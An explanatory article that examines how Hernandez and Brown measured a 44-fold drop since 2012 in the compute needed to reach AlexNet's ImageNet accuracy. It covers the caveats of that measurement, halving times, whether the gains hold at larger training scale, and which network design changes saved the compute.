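# How much less compute ImageNet classification needs than in 2012, and whether the gain depends on training scale

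## Background: ImageNet, AlexNet and the cost of training

Image classification is the task of assigning a photograph to one category from a fixed list. Its best-known test is ImageNet-1k, a set of about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories, which grew out of an annual contest that began in 2010. AlexNet, a neural network, won the contest by a wide margin in 2012. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI found that training a network to match AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to published results and estimated that better algorithms halve the computation needed about every nine months (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 months).

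### The contest and its scoring

The full ImageNet collection is far larger than the contest set. Its builders took the noun entries of WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and gathered candidate pictures for each from image search engines. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each picture matched its entry. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' own account of the contest, reports that the collection held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 entries by August 2014.

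For the contest, the organisers cut ImageNet down to 1,000 categories, none of which contains another, and they did not change the list after 2012. The categories include 120 breeds of dog, so some of the distinctions are fine. Contestants received 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per category, and 50,000 validation images for checking their progress. A further 100,000 test images came without labels, and contestants uploaded their answers to a server that scored them. Because the images and the test have stayed the same, a network from 2019 can attempt the same task as AlexNet. The labels are also fairly accurate. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five errors.

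Each image has a single label, even if it shows more than one thing. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program has no way to determine which of the two the annotators chose. The organisers therefore let each program give up to five labels per image and counted the answer as correct if the right one was among them. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images that a program gets right under this rule. Top-1 accuracy counts only the label that the program ranks first. Many papers report error instead, which is 100% minus accuracy. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, both measures ranked the contestants in the same order, so from 2012 the contest used top-5 alone.

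A single AlexNet has a top-5 accuracy of about 82% on the validation images and a top-1 accuracy of about 59%. The difference matters when comparing the two efficiency studies, because Hernandez and Brown use top-5 accuracy and Erdil and Besiroglu use top-1.

### What AlexNet did

The winners of 2010 and 2011 used visual features that researchers designed by hand, such as summaries of local edges and textures, and trained a comparatively simple classifier on them. AlexNet instead learned its features from the pixels. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe a network with eight layers of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, about 60 million in all. The first five layers are convolutional, which means that each slides a set of small filters across its input.

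AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which the team had first trained on the full ImageNet collection. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest data gave 16.4%, the figure that most lists of winners use, and a single network gave 18.2%. "AlexNet-level accuracy" can therefore mean several things. Hernandez and Brown trained a later re-implementation of a single network and used its 79.1% top-5 accuracy as their target, a little below the original network's 81.8%.

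Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a turning point. The next year, 24 teams entered, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. The winning error then fell quickly, as the table shows for selected years. The figures for 2011 and 2013 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the rest from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
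|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (hand-designed features) | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (hand-designed features) | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on the same task. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, but the dataset stayed in use and AlexNet was still the natural starting point for long comparisons. Hernandez and Brown chose AlexNet because it set off the wave of interest in neural networks and because many people still cared about ImageNet as a benchmark, so the trend covers a long period. AlexNet's accuracy is also a practical target because nearly every serious network since 2012 can reach it, whereas few of the early ones could have reached the accuracy of a 2019 network with a realistic amount of compute.

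### Counting the cost of a training run

Training starts from random weights. The computer runs a small batch of images (128 for AlexNet) through the network to get predictions (the forward pass). It then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the errors (the backward pass). It shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the errors, then takes the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet for roughly 90 epochs, which took five to six days on two graphics processors with three gigabytes of memory each.

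Days are a poor unit for comparing algorithms, because a faster chip shortens them without any change to the method. Researchers count arithmetic instead. One addition or multiplication of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the training compute of a network is the number of FLOP in its training run. Erdil and Besiroglu give the usual formula:

training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × number of epochs × number of training images

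Training on one image takes about three times the compute of a forward pass, because the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass. Hernandez and Brown counted 0.77 billion FLOP for one forward pass of AlexNet, so 90 epochs over 1.28 million images come to about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Erdil and Besiroglu use 4.7 × 10¹⁷ for the original run, about 1.8 times as much. Compute figures are therefore best treated as estimates, and small ratios between figures from different sources should be given little weight. When a paper does not describe its network fully enough to count operations, researchers multiply the training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used, often about 0.3.

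Given the formula, a new method can save compute by using fewer operations per image or by reaching the desired accuracy in fewer epochs.

Training compute covers a single run and excludes the failed attempts and the search for good settings that came before, which for some methods use a large share of the total compute. Hernandez and Brown list this among the limitations of their study. Some improvements make a network easier to tune and so reduce the uncounted compute, while automated searches for a good network design add to it.

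### Two ways to describe a better algorithm

A learning curve shows a network's accuracy against the amount of training so far. Hernandez and Brown measured training in FLOP, which makes the curves of different networks comparable. GoogLeNet's curve lies above AlexNet's at every amount of compute, and the curve of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, lies above that of VGG-11, an 11-layer network from 2014. VGG-11 ends up more accurate than AlexNet, but it needs more compute to reach every accuracy that AlexNet can reach. Whether it is an improvement therefore depends on whether the goal is higher final accuracy or less compute for an accuracy both networks can reach.

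The gap between two curves of accuracy against compute can be measured vertically or horizontally. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls the vertical gap, the increase in accuracy for the same compute, the "performance effect". It calls the horizontal gap, the reduction in compute needed for the same accuracy, the "access effect".

The AlexNet paper describes one change that sped up training and one that lengthened it. Krizhevsky and colleagues replaced the usual S-shaped response of the artificial neurons with a simpler function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. With this change, a four-layer network reached 25% training error six times faster on a smaller image dataset. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each step. Dropout roughly doubled the number of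 training steps needed, but without it the network overfitted badly, fitting the training images much better than new ones.

Most machine-learning papers report the vertical gap, usually as a new record accuracy, and often don't mention the compute used. Hernandez and Brown object that such gains are hard to interpret. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points. The horizontal gap is measured in compute, much as computer scientists have long judged sorting methods by how many operations they need to produce the same result. In this sense, a method is more algorithmically efficient if it needs less training compute to reach a target accuracy.

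An invented example shows how this becomes a rate of progress. Suppose that method A dates from January 2014 and method B from January 2018, and that both give the following top-5 accuracies on ImageNet-1k:

| Training compute | Method A (2014) | Method B (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 62% | 80% |
| 400 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 80% | 88% |

At the smaller budget B is 18 points more accurate. To compare costs, fix the target at 80%: A needs 400 units and B needs 25, so the gain is a factor of 16. This factor is the compute-equivalent gain, the number by which one would have to multiply the old method's compute for it to match the new method. Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or four halvings, and they took 48 months, which makes the halving time 12 months. In general:

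halving time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(compute-equivalent gain)

At a target of 88%, B needs 400 units, but the table does not show what A would need. If A needed 1,600 units, the gain would be only 4-fold and the halving time 24 months. If A needed 40,000 units, the gain would be 100-fold and the halving time about 7 months. A might also never reach 88%, in which case there is no factor to report. We can't determine which of these is true from the comparison at 80%.

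### Effective compute

Effective compute is the actual training FLOP multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If B does with 25 units of compute in 2018 what A did with 400 in 2014, then B's 25 units count as 400 units of effective compute, with 2014 as the reference date. When OpenAI announced the 44-fold result, it compared this to adjusting dollars for inflation, except that a unit of compute achieves more each year.

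Hernandez and Brown used effective compute to estimate how far AI had come between 2012 and 2018. Over that period, the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and they measured a 25-fold gain in efficiency at AlexNet's accuracy. They multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute. They call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest. They think 25 is more likely too low than too high, because efficiency had improved faster in machine translation and game playing and because their method gives no credit for achieving something for the first time. But the multiplication is valid only if the changes that cut compute 25-fold for a small image classifier would cut it by the same factor in a run many thousands of times larger, and neither reason establishes that.

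Whether the gain depends on training scale matters because forecasts of AI progress multiply algorithmic gains by the growth in training compute. The result is reliable only if gains measured on small runs also hold on large ones.

Forecasts well beyond vision now also combine growth in training compute with algorithmic progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) does this for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model, and estimates that effective compute grows more than tenfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a single "algorithmic multiplier" to convert training compute into effective compute, whatever the size of the run. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise treats better algorithms as equivalent to more hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) criticises the assumption behind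 such calculations that efficiency improves smoothly regardless of compute level. If the gains instead depend on scale, limits on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and the two trends could not be forecast separately.

Little data exists that could settle whether algorithmic gains depend on training scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress both horizontally and vertically, could not examine scale dependence because it had too few starting models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute. ImageNet is well suited to the question because the task has stayed fixed and a training run takes little enough compute to repeat. The questions to answer are how small the compute budgets were on which Hernandez and Brown, and Erdil and Besiroglu, measured their gains, and whether those gains would shrink, hold or grow with larger budgets.

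## How the 44-fold reduction was measured

To compare networks at AlexNet's accuracy, Hernandez and Brown needed to know how much compute each had used when it first matched AlexNet. Published papers seldom include that number, because a network from 2017 passes AlexNet's accuracy long before its training ends. So Hernandez and Brown trained 15 networks themselves, including AlexNet, and recorded how many epochs each took to reach that accuracy. They got the figures for a sixteenth, EfficientNet-b0, from its creators.

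### Training the networks again

Hernandez and Brown wrote almost no new code. They took most of the networks from the example models of PyTorch, a free toolkit for building neural networks. For MobileNet and ShuffleNet, two families of small networks designed for phones, they used other people's public implementations.

Hernandez and Brown trained every network for 90 epochs in batches of 256 images, with the same optimiser, the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights. The main setting that varied was the learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the weights. It started at 0.1 for most networks and at 0.01 for older designs without batch normalisation, which keeps the signals between layers in a steady range. It then fell by a factor of 1,000 over a full run. The exception was AlexNet, for which they kept the original schedule, which they describe as a tenfold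 cut every 30 epochs.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" used little tuning. As a check, it tested three starting learning rates and three total learning-rate reductions on ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, and PyTorch's suggested values did best. Using the same settings for every network keeps the comparison simple but suits some networks better than others. Some of the retrained copies were less accurate than the networks in the original papers. ResNet-50 reached 92.8% top-5 accuracy, against 93.3% originally, and GoogLeNet reached 88.0%, against 89.9%. The first ShuffleNet reached 64.6% top-1 accuracy, against 67.6%. A copy that trains worse than the original probably also takes longer to reach the target accuracy, so shortfalls like these would make the measured gains too small.

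The target of 79.1% top-5 accuracy came from a copy of AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown list the original paper's result as 83.0%, about four points higher, but much of that gap may come from differences in scoring. Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the 83.0% on images from the 2010 contest and averaged the network's predictions over ten patches of each image (the four corners and the centre, plus their mirror images). Hernandez and Brown scored every network on a single central patch.

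### From epochs to FLOP

The compute that a network needs to match AlexNet follows from the formula for training compute, counting only the epochs until the network reaches 79.1%. For AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0 this gives:

- AlexNet: 0.77 × 10⁹ × 3 × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP
- EfficientNet-b0: 0.39 × 10⁹ × 3 × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 4 ≈ 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

Dividing one by the other gives 44.4. The number of images and the factor of 3 cancel, so the ratio depends only on operations per image and epochs, as (0.77 × 90) ÷ (0.39 × 4). The factor of 3 is an approximation. *What's the backward-forward FLOP ratio for neural networks* describes a test on a simple network in which the first layer's backward pass needed no more computation than its forward pass. A small error like this affects all the networks in roughly the same way, so it hardly changes the ratio.

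The next table lists the networks that held the record for least compute at some point between 2012 and 2019. The dates come from *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public tracker that OpenAI set up alongside the paper ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art"). One petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP.

| Network | Date | Billion operations per image | Epochs to target | Total petaFLOP | Gain over AlexNet |
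|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 0.77 | 90 | 266.1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 2.00 | 8 | 61.4 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 0.57 | 11 | 24.0 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 0.14 | 24 | 12.9 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.14 | 20 | 10.8 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 0.39 | 4 | 6.0 | 44 |

The record-holders saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet uses 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet but reaches the target in 8 epochs instead of 90. The ShuffleNets need 20 epochs or more, but each image takes less than a fifth of AlexNet's operations. EfficientNet-b0 halves the operations per image and cuts the epochs 22-fold.

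The other ten networks never held the record for least compute, and two of them, VGG-11 (368 petaFLOP) and Wide ResNet-50 (308 petaFLOP), needed more than AlexNet. ResNet-50 needed 119 petaFLOP, nearly twice as much as the older GoogLeNet, although its final accuracy is far higher. The 44-fold gain describes the known method that needed the least compute at each date. A typical new network of the period did much worse by this measure, because its designers mostly aimed for final accuracy.

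### A mislabelled column and a doubtful unit

In the appendix of Hernandez and Brown's paper, the absolute compute figures have the wrong unit. The column that lists 266.1 for AlexNet and 6.0 for EfficientNet-b0 is headed "teraflop/s-days", but the values are totals in petaFLOP. A teraflop/s-day is 10¹² operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so under that heading AlexNet's training would have taken 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 86 times the total calculated from its epochs and operations per image. The tracker gives the correct conversions, 3.1 teraflop/s-days for AlexNet and 0.069 for EfficientNet-b0. The error does not affect the 44-fold ratio.

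The number of operations per image depends on how they are counted. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying an input by a weight and adding the product to a running total. This pair of operations is called a multiply-add, and strictly counted it is two FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute behind AI systems, uses the strict count in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* because chip makers usually do the same when they state peak speeds.

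Hernandez and Brown counted each multiply-add pair as one operation. They took most of their counts from a PyTorch library. In the library's early listing, PyPI's *pytorch-OpCounter*, the developer gave AlexNet 0.71 billion "FLOPs". In the current listing, PyPI's *THOP*, the same column is headed "MACs", for multiply-accumulate operations, and AlexNet's count is 0.77 billion, the same as in Hernandez and Brown's appendix. VGG-11's count is nearly the same in both listings (7.75 and 7.74 billion), so the developer renamed the column without changing what it counts.

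Both figures in the ratio count multiply-adds, though they come from different sources. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) calls its 0.39 billion operations "FLOPs", but it lists ResNet-50 at 4.1 billion in the same unit, which closely matches the library's count of 4.14 billion multiply-adds. A mismatch in units would have made the ratio wrong by a factor of two.

Under the strict count, AlexNet's run comes to about 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and EfficientNet-b0's to about 1.2 × 10¹⁶, and the ratio is still 44. An earlier OpenAI analysis of the growth in training compute, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, did include the doubling:

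1.2 million images × 90 epochs × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 470 petaFLOP

As a check, OpenAI also estimated the total from the hardware. Two graphics processors, each with a peak of 1.58 teraFLOP per second, perform about 500 petaFLOP in five and a half days at a third of that peak. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same figure of 470 petaFLOP (4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP) for AlexNet. Most of the 1.8-fold difference between the two studies therefore comes from how they count a multiply-add, so Hernandez and Brown's totals need doubling before they are compared with Erdil and Besiroglu's.

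### AlexNet's slow last epochs

A network's accuracy rises steeply at the start of training and then levels off. The target, 79.1%, is AlexNet's accuracy at the end of its run, after it had levelled off. GoogLeNet eventually reaches 88% and ResNet-50 almost 93%, so both pass 79.1% while their accuracy is still rising steeply, at epoch 8. The measurement therefore compares AlexNet's whole run, including the epochs in which it improved most slowly, with only the early epochs in which later networks improved quickly.

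In Hernandez and Brown's copy of AlexNet, the last 28 of the 90 training epochs used almost a third of the compute but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, from 78.8% to 79.1%. They calculate that the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold if the original team had stopped at epoch 62. They report this in a footnote and add that they saw no way to remove the problem without making the measurement much harder to explain.

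The measured gain is proportional to the number of epochs AlexNet ran. If Krizhevsky and his two colleagues had trained for 180 epochs without any further improvement in accuracy, the gain would have been 89-fold. They chose the epoch count in 2012 and had no reason to look for the least compute that would reach 79.1%.

SqueezeNet, a small network from 2016, shows the same effect among the successors, reaching the target late because its final accuracy is only slightly higher. It uses 0.36 billion operations per image, about as many as EfficientNet-b0, but took 53 epochs to reach the 79.1% target, while EfficientNet-b0 took 4. SqueezeNet's final accuracy is 80.6%, compared with 93.3% for EfficientNet-b0.

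The gain is still real, because AlexNet needed most of the slow epochs to reach 79.1% accuracy and EfficientNet-b0 did not. But some of the 44-fold gain arises because the later networks can reach much higher accuracy than the test requires, and the exact size of the gain depends on when AlexNet is considered finished.

### The learning-rate schedule

The choice of learning rate schedule had the largest effect on individual networks. PyTorch's example code on GitHub starts the rate at 0.1 and cuts it tenfold every 30 epochs. With a high rate, the weights move quickly but keep overshooting, and accuracy typically jumps when the rate falls. Under this kind of schedule, many networks with different designs reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut, so their epoch counts depended more on the schedule than on the networks.

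Hernandez and Brown then replaced the steps in the learning rate with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. Final accuracy did not change meaningfully, but the networks learned faster early in training, and their measured efficiency often rose by a factor of 2 to 4.

If GoogLeNet had reached the target at epoch 31 instead of epoch 8, it would have used 31 × 2.00 = 62 billion operations per training image, before the factor of 3, compared with 90 × 0.77 = 69 billion for AlexNet. Its gain would have been 1.1-fold instead of 4.3-fold. At 31 epochs, ShuffleNet v2's gain would have fallen less, from 25-fold to 16-fold, because it needed 20 epochs even with the smooth schedule.

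The smooth schedule is defensible because a researcher who only wanted AlexNet's accuracy would not wait 30 epochs for a cut in the learning rate, and the change is small and general enough that it favours no single design. But AlexNet kept its stepped schedule, and a smooth one might have brought it to 79.1% accuracy sooner too, which would make the gain smaller than 44-fold.

### How EfficientNet-b0 differs from the rest

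The final record was measured outside the uniform procedure. Mingxing Tan, one of EfficientNet's two creators, gave Hernandez and Brown points from its learning curve and ran an additional experiment for them with a shorter warm-up, the phase at the start of training in which the learning rate climbs gradually to its full value. EfficientNet's warm-up normally lasted five epochs, and Tan shortened it to one. With the usual warm-up, the network would still have been in that phase at epoch 4, so the change probably helped it reach the target so early.

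Tan and Le also used a different optimiser (RMSProp), a different activation function, image distortions selected by an automated search, and stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers during training. They attribute their results partly to "better training settings that are customized for EfficientNet". The 1.8-fold improvement from ShuffleNet v2 to EfficientNet-b0 therefore combines a better network with better training. Both are algorithmic progress in the broad sense, but ShuffleNet v2 might also have gained from a tailored recipe, so the 25-fold figure for 2018 is the last one measured with nearly uniform settings.

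Rounding to whole epochs also affects the measured gain, because EfficientNet-b0 needed so few. The gain would have been 36-fold if it had taken five epochs and 59-fold if it had taken three.

### Reasons why 44 could be too low

Hernandez and Brown think their method probably understates progress. It doesn't count the improvement AlexNet itself made, and they also give four reasons why 44 could be too low even at AlexNet's accuracy.

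The most important reason the 44-fold figure may be too low is that only AlexNet was tuned for AlexNet's accuracy. Researchers usually choose settings that give the best result at the end of training, not the fastest start, and Hernandez and Brown did very little to speed up the early epochs. Changing the learning-rate schedule alone could save a factor of 2 to 4, so further tuning would probably save more. This argument is weakened, though, by the fact that nobody tuned AlexNet for speed either. Its creators wanted the most accurate network they could train, and they spent 28 epochs on the last 0.3 points of accuracy, which suggests that they could have used less compute too.

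Hernandez and Brown also believe that their copy of AlexNet had a better initialisation (choice of random starting weights) than the original. The original paper describes a fairly simple scheme, with weights drawn from a narrow bell curve and some of the network's constants set to 1 to speed up early learning. Because Hernandez and Brown count all 90 epochs of AlexNet's training, a better start would not reduce its measured compute, but it could raise its final accuracy, which is the target for every other network. With the original initialisation, the target might have been slightly lower and later networks might have reached it sooner. They do not estimate the size of this effect.

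The last two reasons concern hardware. Many later networks can train with lower-precision numbers, which have fewer digits and are faster for chips to process, but a FLOP count treats a low-precision operation like any other. Programmers have also learned to keep graphics processors busier and to write faster routines for them. Neither change reduces the number of operations, so the 44-fold figure leaves both out. Both matter to anyone who pays for training by the hour, but whether they belong in a measure that Hernandez and Brown designed to separate algorithms from hardware is debatable.

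### The halving time

The tracker dates AlexNet to 1 June 2012 and EfficientNet to 28 May 2019, 84 months apart. A 44-fold reduction is 5.46 halvings, so the compute needed halved about every 15.4 months. Hernandez and Brown give 16 months, perhaps because they used a different method. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all six records gives 15.8 months, which rounds to their figure. One of their tables lists the period as six years instead of seven, but six years does not fit the dates and would imply a halving time of about 13 months.

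Changing the assumptions affects the halving time much less than the gain. The table applies the same calculation to several versions of the comparison. Only the gains of 44, 30 and 25 come from Hernandez and Brown, and the other figures are calculated from their data.

| Comparison | Gain | Months | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to EfficientNet-b0 | 44 | 84 | 15 months |
| The same, with EfficientNet-b0 at 5 epochs | 36 | 84 | 16 months |
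| The same, with AlexNet stopped at 62 epochs | 30 | 84 | 17 months |
| AlexNet to ShuffleNet v2 | 25 | 73 | 16 months |
| The same, with AlexNet stopped at 62 epochs | 17 | 73 | 18 months |

The halving time depends on the logarithm of the gain, so cutting the gain by a third over a period this long lengthens the halving time by only about two months. The uncertainty about AlexNet's stopping point therefore matters little for forecasts of how fast compute requirements will fall. It matters more for estimates of effective compute, which are proportional to the gain and would also fall by a third.

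Progress was also less steady than a single rate suggests. GoogLeNet cut the required compute 4.3-fold in the first 28 months, a halving time of 13 months. The next record, MobileNet, came 31 months later and cut compute a further 2.6-fold, a halving time of 23 months. The remaining three records followed within about two years and brought another 4-fold reduction, again with a halving time of 13 months. Because there are only six points, two or three designs determine the trend.

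Hernandez and Brown compare their result with Moore's Law, which OpenAI takes to mean that the cost of computation halves every two years. Over the same seven years, this rate would have made training 11 times cheaper. Their claim that algorithms improved faster than hardware holds in every row of the table.

OpenAI invited other researchers to submit newer records to the tracker, but as of early 2025 it had not been updated since 1 June 2020, seven weeks after OpenAI created it. The series therefore ends with EfficientNet-b0.

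## Which changes to the networks saved the compute

The compute that a network needs to reach AlexNet's accuracy is proportional to its epochs times its operations per image, so the 44-fold gain splits into one factor for each. Hernandez and Brown give both factors for every network that held the record, measured against AlexNet:

| Network | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from fewer operations per image | Total gain |
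|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

A factor below 1 is a loss, as with GoogLeNet's operations per image.

Most of the final gain comes from training for fewer epochs, or passes through the data. EfficientNet-b0's 44-fold gain is about 5.5 halvings of compute, of which about 4.5 come from fewer epochs and one from fewer operations per image. A year earlier, with ShuffleNet v2, the two factors had contributed almost equally. Compared with ShuffleNet v2, EfficientNet-b0 needed a fifth as many epochs but almost three times as many operations per image, for a net gain of 1.8 times.

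The larger factor, 22, is less certain than the smaller one. It would fall to about 15 if AlexNet's run ended at epoch 62, and it depends on EfficientNet-b0's special training recipe.

A bigger network uses more operations per image but usually needs fewer epochs. ResNet-34 uses twice as many operations per image as ResNet-18 and reaches the target in 9 epochs instead of 15, so its total compute is a fifth higher. Widening ShuffleNet v2 to about twice the operations cuts its epochs from 20 to 13 but raises its total compute by 43%. A new design therefore saves compute only if it reduces operations per image or epochs by a larger factor than it increases the other.

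Hernandez and Brown credit the gain to five changes: batch normalisation, residual connections, sparser convolutions, architecture search and a better choice of network size. These attributions are informed judgements. To measure what each change contributed, they would have had to run a full set of ablations, removing the changes one at a time from the successful networks, keeping the size constant and training again. They ran only a few, and relied partly on what the designers of each network credited. They point out that designers have an incentive to emphasise whatever is new.

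### Batch normalisation

Each layer of a network takes its input from the layers below. When training changes the lower layers, the inputs to the upper layers shift too, and in a deep network small shifts can grow from layer to layer. Before 2015, researchers kept training stable with low learning rates and careful starting weights. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed rescaling the signals inside the network at every step. For each channel (the output of one filter), the network computes the mean μ and variance σ² over the current batch of images and transforms each value x:

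x̂ = (x − μ) ÷ √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its weights, so it can restore the original scale wherever that works better. After training, fixed averages replace the batch statistics, so a prediction doesn't depend on which other images are in the batch.

The backward pass has to account for the rescaling. When Ioffe and Szegedy left it out in early experiments, some weights kept growing without any effect on the output, and training diverged. When it is included, a layer's output doesn't depend on the overall size of its weights, and larger weights receive smaller updates, so the network can train at a much higher learning rate.

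Ioffe and Szegedy tested batch normalisation on a variant of GoogLeNet. Without normalisation, the network took 31 million steps to reach its best top-1 accuracy, 72.2%. With normalisation alone, it reached that accuracy in 13.3 million steps, 2.3 times fewer. They then raised the learning rate fivefold, removed dropout, lowered the learning rate faster during training and made several smaller changes, which cut the number to 2.1 million steps, 14 times fewer than the original. Normalisation made the higher learning rate possible, because the original network's weights grew without limit at that rate. Some of the other changes might have helped the original network too. For example, shuffling the training images more thoroughly added about one point of accuracy.

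Hernandez and Brown cite this result as a 14-fold reduction in floating-point operations. Ioffe and Szegedy counted steps, but the batch size and almost all of the network stayed the same, so the reductions in steps and operations are nearly equal. But there is little reason to expect a similar factor at AlexNet's accuracy. The target of 72.2% was the old network's final accuracy, so the comparison includes its slowest stretch of training, as the comparison with AlexNet does. The old run was also extremely long, at about 775 epochs (31 million steps of 32 images) compared with AlexNet's 90.

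In Hernandez and Brown's data, large networks reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly even without batch normalisation. VGG-11, which lacks it, took 12 epochs, compared with 8 for ResNet-50, which has it. Small networks may depend on it more. Hernandez and Brown tried a few times to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, and it learned nothing, though they suspect that carefully chosen starting weights would have helped. Batch normalisation may therefore have contributed to the 44-fold gain mainly by making it possible to train networks that use very little compute.

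### Residual connections

Before 2015, adding layers to a network often made it worse, even though deeper networks can represent more complicated functions. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks and got a top-1 error of 27.9% with 18 layers and 28.5% with 34. The deeper network also made more errors on the training images, which rules out overfitting. It should have done at least as well, because it could copy the 18 layers of the smaller network and let the rest pass their input through unchanged. Training did not find that solution, even with three times as many steps.

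He and colleagues added shortcuts that carry a block's input around the block and add it to the output. If F(x) is what the layers in the block compute from the input x, the block's output is:

y = F(x) + x

The block can now pass its input through unchanged just by pushing F towards zero, which is easier than learning to copy the input. The addition takes almost no compute. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network's stayed at 27.9%.

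Adding shortcuts to the 18-layer network did not improve its final accuracy, but made it learn faster at first. Since modern networks pass AlexNet's accuracy early in training, this initial speed matters more for the 44-fold reduction in compute than the extra accuracy of very deep networks. He et al. show the faster learning in their learning curves but do not calculate how much compute it saves.

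A follow-up paper, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), tested shortcuts that modify the signal they carry, for example with learned gates. These networks had more parameters than networks with plain shortcuts and could have learned to behave like them, but their training error was higher. Plain shortcuts therefore help by making the network easier to train.

No network from He and colleagues' paper set a record for the least compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. Hernandez and Brown credit residual connections because ShuffleNet and EfficientNet use them. The first ShuffleNet does, but *ShuffleNet V2* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) dropped the step that adds a block's input to its output. In each of the new network's basic blocks, half of the channels skip the convolutions and are then concatenated with the other half. The signal still has a direct path through the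 network, so the two designs probably help for similar reasons.

### Sparser convolutions

In a standard convolutional layer, every filter reads all the input channels. A layer with M input channels, N output channels, filters of k × k positions and channels of F × F positions needs k² × M × N × F² multiply-adds.

A depthwise separable convolution splits the work into two steps. The depthwise step applies one k × k filter to each input channel separately, which takes k² × M × F² multiply-adds. The pointwise step then mixes the channels at each position with 1 × 1 filters, which takes M × N × F². Dividing the sum by the cost of the standard layer gives:

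cost ratio = 1/N + 1/k²

For a layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels, 3 × 3 filters and a 14 × 14 grid:

- Standard: 9 × 256 × 256 × 196 ≈ 115.6 million
- Depthwise step: 9 × 256 × 196 ≈ 0.45 million
- Pointwise step: 256 × 256 × 196 ≈ 12.8 million

The two steps together need 13.3 million multiply-adds, about 8.7 times fewer than the standard layer. This matches the formula, since 1/256 + 1/9 ≈ 0.115, or about 1/8.7. With more output channels, the saving approaches a factor of 9, the square of the filter width. Larger filters save more, and EfficientNet uses 5 × 5 filters in several of its stages.

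The separable layer is a restricted version of the standard one, so it could be less accurate. *MobileNetV2* (2018) describes it as a drop-in replacement that works almost as well. In *MobileNets* (2017), Howard, Zhu and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy by building the same network both ways. The standard version needed 4.87 billion multiply-adds per image and reached 71.7% top-1 accuracy. The separable version needed 0.57 billion, 8.6 times fewer, and reached 70.6%.

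MobileNet v1 uses only 1.35 times fewer operations per image than AlexNet, because it has 28 layers and AlexNet has 8. With standard convolutions instead of depthwise separable ones, it would have needed more than six times as many operations as AlexNet. The more efficient convolutions thus made a deeper network practical, and much of their benefit probably appears as fewer training epochs. The same may be true of GoogLeNet, whose designers named sparsity as their main inspiration. It uses more operations per image than AlexNet, and its whole gain comes from needing fewer epochs.

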